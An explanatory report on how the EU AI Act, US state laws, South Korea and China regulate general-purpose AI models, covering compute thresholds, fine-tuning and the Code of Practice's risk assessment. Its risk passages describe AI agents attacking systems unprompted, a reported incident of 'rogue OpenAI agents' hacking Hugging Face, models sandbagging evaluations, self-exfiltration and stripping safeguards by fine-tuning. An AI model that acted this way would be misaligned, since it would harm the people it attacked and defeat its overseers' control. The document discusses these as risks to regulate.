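# Regulating general-purpose and foundation AI models: risk assessment, training-data disclosure and shutdown requirements

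## What is a general-purpose AI model, and why regulate the model itself?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each of which can translate a contract, write software, describe a photograph and answer a question about tax. The term "general-purpose AI model" comes from European Union law. Researchers usually say "foundation model" for much the same thing, and "frontier model" for the most capable ones of their time. Older AI laws mostly dealt with particular uses, such as hiring or lending. More recent ones also place duties on the developer, the organisation that trains the model, regardless of how customers use it.

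### Training, running and releasing a model

A general-purpose AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method, self-supervision, in which a program hides words in a text and the model predicts them. After each round of predictions, the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct words more likely. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text, using thousands of chips. They do not enter rules of grammar or facts about tax by hand. The model's abilities are a by-product of better prediction and are spread across billions of weights, so engineers can seldom fix a fault by finding and deleting a single line.

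The builders of a bank's credit-scoring model start with a specific task. They train the model on past loans whose outcomes they know, then test it on other past loans that they held back. The developer of a general-purpose model starts without that kind of defined task or test, which causes much of the legal difficulty.

After this first stage, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that, for example, it follows instructions or refuses to help with a crime. Other companies can fine-tune it too. Wang and colleagues point out that these companies can do so without knowing how the developer built the original, and that the developer may not know what they plan to do with it. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

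Some developers keep the weights on computers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive a reply. These developers can monitor how the model is used, change it quickly or close a customer's account. Other developers release "open-weight" models by publishing the weights for download. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, fine-tune it and train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

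### The model, the system and the companies around them

A software firm might build a chatbot for a hospital to answer patients' questions before surgery. The firm rents a model from a large AI company through an API, writes instructions for it, connects it to the hospital's leaflets, and adds a chat window and a filter that passes urgent messages to a nurse. So the AI company supplies a model, while the software firm supplies an AI system. The EU's AI Act of 2024 depends on this distinction. Under its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, models are essential components of AI systems, but a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

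The companies also have different legal roles. Under the Act's definitions, set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the AI company is the model's provider (Americans would say its developer). The software firm is a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into a system. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. If the hospital's own engineers had built the chatbot and put it into service under the hospital's name, the hospital would be both the system's provider and its deployer. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, adds that duties may apply to both the model's provider and the system's provider.

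The line between developers and deployers is blurred in practice because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both train models and offer finished products to the public. For this reason Brookings, in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, calls the distinction a loophole that invites evasion. The boundary between model and system is also unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, traces most official definitions back to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and concludes that later versions compounded the original ambiguities. These distinctions matter when something goes wrong. If the hospital's chatbot tells a patient to stop eating at the wrong hour, the cause may lie in the weights, in the software firm's instructions or in an out-of-date leaflet, and a different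 company is responsible in each case.

### How models came into the EU's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) said the aim was to address the risks of "certain uses" of AI, and the proposal accordingly sorted AI systems by purpose, as the final Act still does. The Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists banned practices such as social scoring, and high-risk uses such as marking exams, sifting CVs and deciding who gets a loan. Most other systems face light duties or none.

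A model that can mark exams, sift CVs and write poems has no obvious place on such a list. Madiega (2023) writes in *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, a research note for the European Parliament, that the proposal contained no specific provisions on general-purpose AI. Scientists warned that classifying systems by intended purpose would leave a loophole, because the law would cover applications but not the models underlying them. Madiega reports that they disagreed on a remedy. Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted a separate risk category for general-purpose systems, with monitoring for systemic risk. Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted the Act to concentrate on high-risk applications of the models. Engler and Renda preferred soft commitments, such as a voluntary code of conduct.

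It was known before ChatGPT appeared that the EU's AI Act did not properly cover general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member governments, had added provisions on general-purpose AI to its version by December 2022, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. ChatGPT was then only weeks old, which is too short a time for 27 governments to agree on a legal text. CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, writes that the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to make the Act fit generative models after ChatGPT's release, which is a fair description of the politics. Parliament adopted its own version, with a layered set of rules, in June 2023. The Council's provisions were aimed at general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, while Parliament's were aimed at foundation models before anyone had built them into a product.

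In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected. Their joint paper, which Reuters described in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would write model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities and limits, and a governance body could check them. There would be no sanctions at first, but governments could introduce them later if developers broke the code. The three governments argued that the danger lies in applications, so the Act should regulate only those. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, also told Reuters that Europe needed such an approach "to play in the top AI league worldwide".

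Domestic AI companies had pressed the three governments to take this position, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023), a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission replied with a compromise that kept stricter rules for more powerful models but weakened regulation overall. On 28 November, Spain, which was chairing the Council, circulated a version in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). This text merged the rival drafts under the term "general-purpose AI model", and the Spanish presidency said its provisions contained "only very limited obligations". Developers of models that posed systemic risk, which the draft identified partly by training compute, would have further duties. Developers could demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, and the drafters noted in a footnote that model cards still had to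 be mentioned.

The three governments lost on the main point, since the law would now bind model developers directly, but they did get codes and a light set of basic duties. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023, and Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. It entered into force that August. The AI Office, a new part of the Commission, supervises the rules in its separate chapter on general-purpose models. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation but questions how enforceable and future-proof it is.

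### Should duties attach to the model or to its use?

The argument of November 2023 has not gone away, and it is better than the lobbying around it might suggest.

Those who favour duties on models argue first that developers know things about a model that the companies building on it do not. The software firm in the hospital example can query the model, but it cannot see the training data or the developer's test results unless the developer shares them. The Act's recitals and the European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise say that downstream companies need to understand a model's capabilities and limits to build on it safely and meet their own legal duties.

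Outsiders regularly test models, and a customer can fine-tune a model or put a filter in front of it, so supporters overstate the case when they argue, as they often do, that only the developer can test or repair a model. But the software firm's repair helps only one hospital. If the model tends to invent drug doses, the same tendency will turn up in every pharmacy app and insurance helpline that runs on it, and the developer of a hosted model can correct it for all of them at once. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes this kind of spread. It covers harms from the most capable models when those harms can spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies between the developer and the end user.

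Some dangers also have no obvious deployer. The recitals in the Council of the EU text list help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent is not running a regulated business and is already breaking the law, so a rule about uses adds little. But the developer may be able to find the capability before releasing the model.

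On the other side, Wang and colleagues have set out the fullest case for regulating uses. They argue that one set of rules can cover credit scoring, hiring and tenant screening because all three raise similar worries about fairness and due process. The uses of general-purpose models raise more varied problems. A tool that writes children's stories raises questions about suitable content, a tool that drafts legal documents may invent citations or expose a client's secrets, and a coding assistant may introduce security holes. A rule for the model itself has to leave out these differences. Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" because they rely on technical properties such as size and training compute, which are easy to measure but poor indicators of harm.

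The same problem makes testing harder. Evaluators can check a credit-scoring model against loans whose outcomes they know. For a general-purpose model, they use benchmarks, which are sets of standard questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. According to Wang and colleagues, benchmark scores are often only tenuously linked to performance on a real task. The developer cannot make up for this by anticipating every use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank: the developer must document known biases in the model's training data, but it probably cannot predict how the risks of using the model in Frankfurt differ from those in London.

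Critics also fear that the cost of complying with duties on models will burden researchers and small companies, which have no compliance departments. The Act's recitals exempt people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes, provide for simplified compliance by small companies, and limit the duties of a company that fine-tunes someone else's model to the changes it has made. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think regulating uses can be just as onerous, and often much more so, because the burden then falls on everyone who adopts the technology. They count only five to ten firms in the United States that build frontier systems, and a duty on those firms would not apply to adopters such as hospitals.

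Ball and Ramakrishnan, however, object to rules based on a model's properties. They argue that such rules will date quickly because capability now depends on the surrounding software and the computing power used at inference as well as on the model. They propose regulating large developers as companies, much as financial regulators supervise banks. Ball later joined the White House science office, and parts of this idea have since entered the American debate. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would stop states from regulating model development for three years but leave them full authority over deployment, as AI Central reported in *Free to Build* (2026). The bill's binding federal requirements would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

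Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different harms in mind. Nearly all the examples Wang and colleagues give are harms that depend on context. The use-based view seems right for those, because no test of a model in isolation will show whether a hospital has deployed it carelessly. The weapons and hacking cases depend far more on what the model can do, and a law that regulates only uses will address them late. The better argument for duties on developers is therefore limited to what the developer alone knows or controls, and it leaves the hospital's own duties unchanged.

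Lawmakers have enacted or debated three such duties. A duty to assess risk is meant to catch dangerous capabilities and serious flaws before they spread to every product that uses the model. A duty to disclose training data is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, which they can hardly do without knowing what the developer used. A duty to be able to shut a model down is meant for cases where the model proves dangerous after release.

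## Which models and developers do the laws cover?

Most laws that impose such duties identify the models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26. China regulates services offered to the public, regardless of training compute.

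### How to estimate training compute

Developers of the largest models seldom publish the figure, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the model's weights. Tokens are the words and word fragments that software splits the training text into. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

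Training a model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. A model of 400 billion parameters trained on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. The larger model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take about a month to reach 10^25 and more than nine months to reach 10^26.

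For "sparse" models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them, the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in its technical paper on the V3 model (2024) that V3 had 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU line. A conventional model of the same total size, trained on the same text, would have used 6 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 was among the strongest open-weight models of its day, so even a strong model can fall below the line.

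### The EU's two levels

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a compute threshold for general-purpose models, which the AI Act's own definition lacks. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, so the final version covers fewer small models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* equates 10^23 with a model of about one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. At roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, a model that small would need some 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, while one with seven billion parameters would need 2.4 trillion.

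This compute level is only indicative. Freshfields gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images, which is not general-purpose however much compute went into it. A model below the level can still qualify if it is general and competent enough.

The rules on systemic risk are firmer. Under the version of the Act in force since July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools and benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the aim was to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

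The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a large impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

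Developers can contest classification by either route under Article 52. A developer whose model meets the compute test, or will meet it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. In the same notification, it may argue that the model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the decision. In practice, the developer has to make the case against classification for a model above the 10^25 threshold, while the Commission has to justify designating a model below it.

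### The American states, South Korea and China

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets one threshold for the computation used in training and another for revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run it intends to take past that threshold. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with further duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

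New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definitions as California's law. The version Governor Kathy Hochul first signed, in December 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models, according to a summary by Norton Rose Fulbright lawyers on the trade site PYMNTS. It also mentioned distilled models, which learn from another model's output. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The definition of a frontier model in the amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) matches California's and no longer refers to distillation. The law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited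 universities. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same two numbers, 10^26 operations and $500 million.

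South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places safety duties on operators of "high-performance" AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute. *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), from the software trade association BSA, explains that the AI must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Asia Business Daily reported that the government took the compute figure from a US national security memorandum and believed in September 2025 that no model in the world yet met it. The Act's revenue and daily user tests only determine which foreign companies must appoint a local agent.

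China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to anyone who uses the technology to offer services to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that develop models for research or for their own staff and offer no service to the public. Coverage does not depend on the model's size, so even a small chatbot on a shopping site must follow the rules.

| Law | Compute test | Other conditions | Room to contest or adjust |
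|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Generates language, or images or video from text | Actual generality overrides the number, either way |
| EU: systemic risk, by presumption | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Developer may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk; Commission can amend the figure |
| EU: systemic risk, by designation | No minimum | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of high-impact models | Developer may seek reassessment after six months |
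| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for "large" developers | State technology department recommends changes to the Legislature each year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test; some link to New York | State office may recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test | State agency may recommend changes in yearly reports from 2029 |
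| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Most advanced technology; widespread and significant risk | Government working group is reviewing the Act |
| China Interim Measures | None | Generative AI service offered to the public | No threshold to contest |

### When does fine-tuning make a company a developer?

Far more companies adapt models than train them from scratch. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that cannot know or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point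 operations for a systemic-risk model and 10^23 for any other.

Very few companies will reach that level. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a modifier would have to use 1.2 × 10^25, as much as training it on another five trillion tokens. A law firm that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of contracts uses about one fifty-thousandth of that. The leniency is deliberate, because many European businesses modify existing models and those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened", a Commission spokesperson told reporters, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

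A modifier that crosses the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The one-third rule applies only to these downstream companies. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that when the original developer trains its own model further, the result is legally still the same model.

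The rule can miss the most worrying modifications because they need little compute. Training an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests, for example, takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original. Under the compute threshold, whoever does this would normally not count as a provider, but the AI Office could still treat them as one because the formal test covers changes in systemic risk.

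California's and New York's laws are less explicit about fine-tuning. Their definitions count the original training run towards a model's total compute, which could suggest that anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model has made another one. But they define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute. This is probably better read as requiring a company to use that much compute itself, which would exclude ordinary fine-tuners.

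South Korea's draft rules could go much further. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that under the draft notice, a company whose "substantial modification" brings an AI within scope would take on every safety duty, including those for training stages it had no part in. If a base model was trained with just under 10^26 operations and a customer's fine-tuning pushed the total over that threshold, the customer would take on all the safety duties and the original developer would have none. BSA has an interest in lighter rules, but this objection is sound because the customer would be responsible for work it cannot inspect.

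### What the EU's open-source exemption covers

The AI Act exempts some developers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the AI Office and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer also must not make money from the model. Charging for commercial use disqualifies it, as does collecting users' personal data in return for access, unless the data is collected strictly for security, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

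A developer that qualifies for the exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, because open weights reveal very little about the data behind them. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which makes sense because a developer cannot recall published weights. In the worked example, the 70-billion-parameter model could benefit from the exemption, but the 400-billion-parameter model could not. California's and New York's laws have no comparable exemption, and both define deploying a model to include making it available for others to copy and modify.

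### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Lawmakers are worried about what a model can do, and they use training compute as indirect evidence of that mainly because it is available early. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the Act's recitals, notes that training takes so much planning that a developer should know in advance whether its model will pass the threshold. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. Under SB 53, when California's technology department reviews the definitions, it should consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complex the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute meets the first two criteria well, but outsiders can check it only roughly because they often have to guess the size of the model and its training data.

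However, compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model acquires many of the large one's abilities with far less compute. The definitions in California and New York do not expressly add the large model's compute to the small model's total. New York's original law addressed distillation, but the amendment removed the reference.

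Reinforcement learning makes training compute hard to count for a different reason. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training reinforces whatever produced the good ones. This can greatly improve the model's mathematics or programming, but the simple formula no longer gives the total compute, because generating the attempts and learning from them both take compute. The state laws count compute used for reinforcement learning but do not specify whether that includes generating the attempts.

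Developers and users can also use more compute when running the model, by letting it work longer on each question or by running many copies at once. The training total doesn't include this compute. A model that falls well below a capability threshold in a quick test may do considerably better with a day to work on a problem.

Any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated because better chips make each operation cheaper and better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Article 51 of the AI Act lists both as reasons for the Commission to amend its thresholds. If, hypothetically, the training compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of four each year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take less than 10^25 within two years.

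A fixed threshold then misses small models with abilities that were at the frontier when lawmakers chose the number, and covers large models that have become ordinary. Raising the threshold would exclude the ordinary large models but miss more of the capable small ones. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, where they found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need "additional legislation". According to BSA, the working group reviewing South Korea's AI Basic Act is expected to consider whether compute is still an appropriate criterion.

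### The alternatives to compute

The alternative is to test capabilities directly. In principle the EU already does so, since its threshold of 10^25 training operations only creates a presumption about capability. But a developer can't test a model it hasn't yet trained, so it wouldn't know whether the law applied until after the expensive training. The results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a hacking test and pass it a month later, once someone has given it better tools. Developers also have a reason not to try very hard if passing a test brings heavy legal duties.

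Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers as companies avoids the arithmetic. Revenue is easy to audit, and the affiliates clause in the state laws stops a large company from avoiding the test by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. The test works less well for new laboratories. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell has no revenue, so it is not a "large frontier developer" however powerful its model. New York's original spending test would have covered it. Congress may add another tier, since the bill text in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) refers to "very large" frontier developers.

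The number of users is a sensible measure for harms that grow as more people use a model, such as the invented drug doses in the earlier hospital example. It is a poor measure for weapons, where a single user may be enough to cause the harm. Users can also only be counted after release, too late to decide which models the release rules should cover. The count misses copies of open-weight models running on other people's computers, and it is zero for a model that the developer uses only internally.

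Compute is still the best first filter, because no other measure is available before training. The EU uses it better than the American states do. There, developers can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a small model that turns out to be dangerous. In California, a model below 10^26 stays outside the frontier rules until the Legislature changes the definition. But the Commission can designate only models it notices, and developers don't have to notify it of models below 10^25.

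## What must developers do about risk under EU law?

Under the AI Act, everyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce the ones they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act describes these further duties in only a few sentences, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote for the Commission.

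### Documentation for every model, risk management for the largest

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the duties of every developer. A developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. It has to hand this over only if the AI Office or a national authority asks. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training compute and energy use.

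The developer must also write a document for companies that build on the model, such as the software firm behind the hospital chatbot. The document must explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties, though the developer may withhold trade secrets. A developer that knows its model tends to invent drug doses should disclose that here. Article 53 also requires a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, but these concern training data rather than risk.

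Article 53 does not require a developer to run any particular test or to withhold a model that does badly in one, so a developer could comply by accurately documenting a poor model.

For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four further duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
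- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, releasing or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not specify which dangers developers must test for, how long they must spend on testing or how much risk is too much. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with these questions in ten commitments spanning 40 pages.

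### From safety framework to risk scenarios

Suppose a developer is training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. The developer has signed the Code and plans to sell access through an API. Partway through training, its engineers notice that the model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

A developer must first write a safety framework, the policy it will apply to its models. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model's release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

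The most important part of the framework is a set of risk tiers. The developer must define them by what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For cyberattacks, a developer might define three tiers. At the first, a model helps a skilled hacker work faster. At the second, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software with some expert guidance, and at the third, it can break into a well-defended network by itself. In the framework, the developer also describes the safeguards needed at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

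The framework also sets points during training, such as each doubling of compute, when the developer runs quick automated tests. In the example, the engineers discover the model's hacking skill through these tests, before training ends. The developer must also state in the framework who is responsible for risk. One way to satisfy the Code is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

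Next, the developer identifies the risks. Signatories must always examine four, whatever the model seems to be good at:

- **Weapons:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

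The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights or public health. It then writes scenarios for each risk it has identified. In one, a criminal group with modest skills uses the API to break into hospital networks. In another, the model is working as an agent on a long task with little supervision and attacks a system that nobody told it to attack. This second scenario involves both cyber offence and loss of control, and it is now plausible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has warned that incidents like the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, by "rogue OpenAI agents" are likely to recur.

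### How the developer measures the danger

The developer now has to find out how good the model is at hacking. Under the Code, evaluators must get the model to perform at least as well as a realistic attacker could, using tools, extra computing time or further training where necessary. If the model breaks into 20 of 100 test programs when it has an hour for each, but 55 when it has a day for each and standard hacking software, the developer should use the second figure, because criminals would have both the time and the software.

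Refusals can hide a model's abilities, so evaluators should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. They must also reduce the chance that the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

Independent outsiders must also test the model. A developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than a "safe reference model", which can be one that has already been through the full process or one that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer can also proceed without outside testers if it searched early and found none who were qualified, but it must then treat their absence as added uncertainty.

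A test score doesn't show how much harm would follow, so the developer also models how the AI's skill could lead to harm. Suppose 50 groups can already mount a serious attack on a hospital network, and each has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year. That makes one expected attack a year (50 × 0.02). If the model increases the number of capable groups to 500 and the 2% chance stays the same, the expected number rises to ten. This estimate depends almost entirely on the figure of 500, which nobody can measure before release. The Code therefore lets developers express their estimates as probabilities, as a matrix of likelihood and impact, or as a word such as "moderate". This is realistic given how little anyone knows, but a regulator will find it hard to dispute a rating like "moderate".

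### The decision to release

The developer adds a safety margin to its findings and compares the result with the tiers it defined in advance. The margin allows for skills that testers missed, improvements after the test and users who get round the safeguards. The example model is clearly in the second tier and close to the third. With the margin added, the developer treats it as a third-tier model, for which the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards than the developer has built so far.

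Under the Code, a signatory may continue developing a model, use it internally or release it only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take whatever steps are necessary, which can include withdrawing a model already on the market.

The developer in the example postpones the launch. It adds a filter that blocks requests for working attack code, and it gives only vetted security companies access to an unfiltered version. Testers try to get past the filter, and the developer repeats the risk assessment with the safeguards in place. If the testers can't get past the filter, the developer can reasonably conclude that the risk is now acceptable.

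The filter would be almost useless if the developer published the weights, because anyone running the model could remove it. The Code requires safeguards that suit how a developer releases its model and can withstand attempts to remove them through further training. It doesn't ban open-weight release, but a developer would struggle to justify releasing a third-tier model that way.

A thief who copied the weights would also escape the filter. The developer must therefore protect the weights against attackers including a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. This duty does not apply if a more capable model is already available for download, because a thief would then gain little from stealing the weaker one.

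By the time of release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions it would no longer consider them so. The report includes the evaluation results, any available reports from outside testers and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version with the main justification without delay. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

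Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information from them.

### Monitoring and incidents after release

The developer then has to watch how people use the model. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as paying outsiders to find faults and searching malware and online forums for signs of misuse. The developer must also give independent researchers free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than a safe reference model. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

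A developer must update the Model Report at least every six months if the model is among the most capable that the developer has on the market, with exceptions for models that have not changed or that it is about to replace. It must also update the report whenever something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

When something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

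| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

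The reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved, not from when the harm occurs. The developer must report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

Suppose that, four months after release, criminals get past the filter and use the model to steal patient records from a hospital. The developer learns of this on a Monday and has until Saturday to send its first report, which must describe the harm, the known chain of events and the developer's response. The root-cause analysis can come later. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Since its case for releasing the model depended on the filter, it must also reassess the risk and revise its Model Report.

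A developer whose model runs only in its customers' own data centres, or whose weights are public, may never learn of such an attack. The Code therefore requires developers to review police and media reports and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents, but these sources will miss attacks in which nobody realises a model was involved.

### Who has signed the Code

Developers do not have to sign the Code. The European Commission describes it as guidance that creates no duties beyond those in the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. However, the Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

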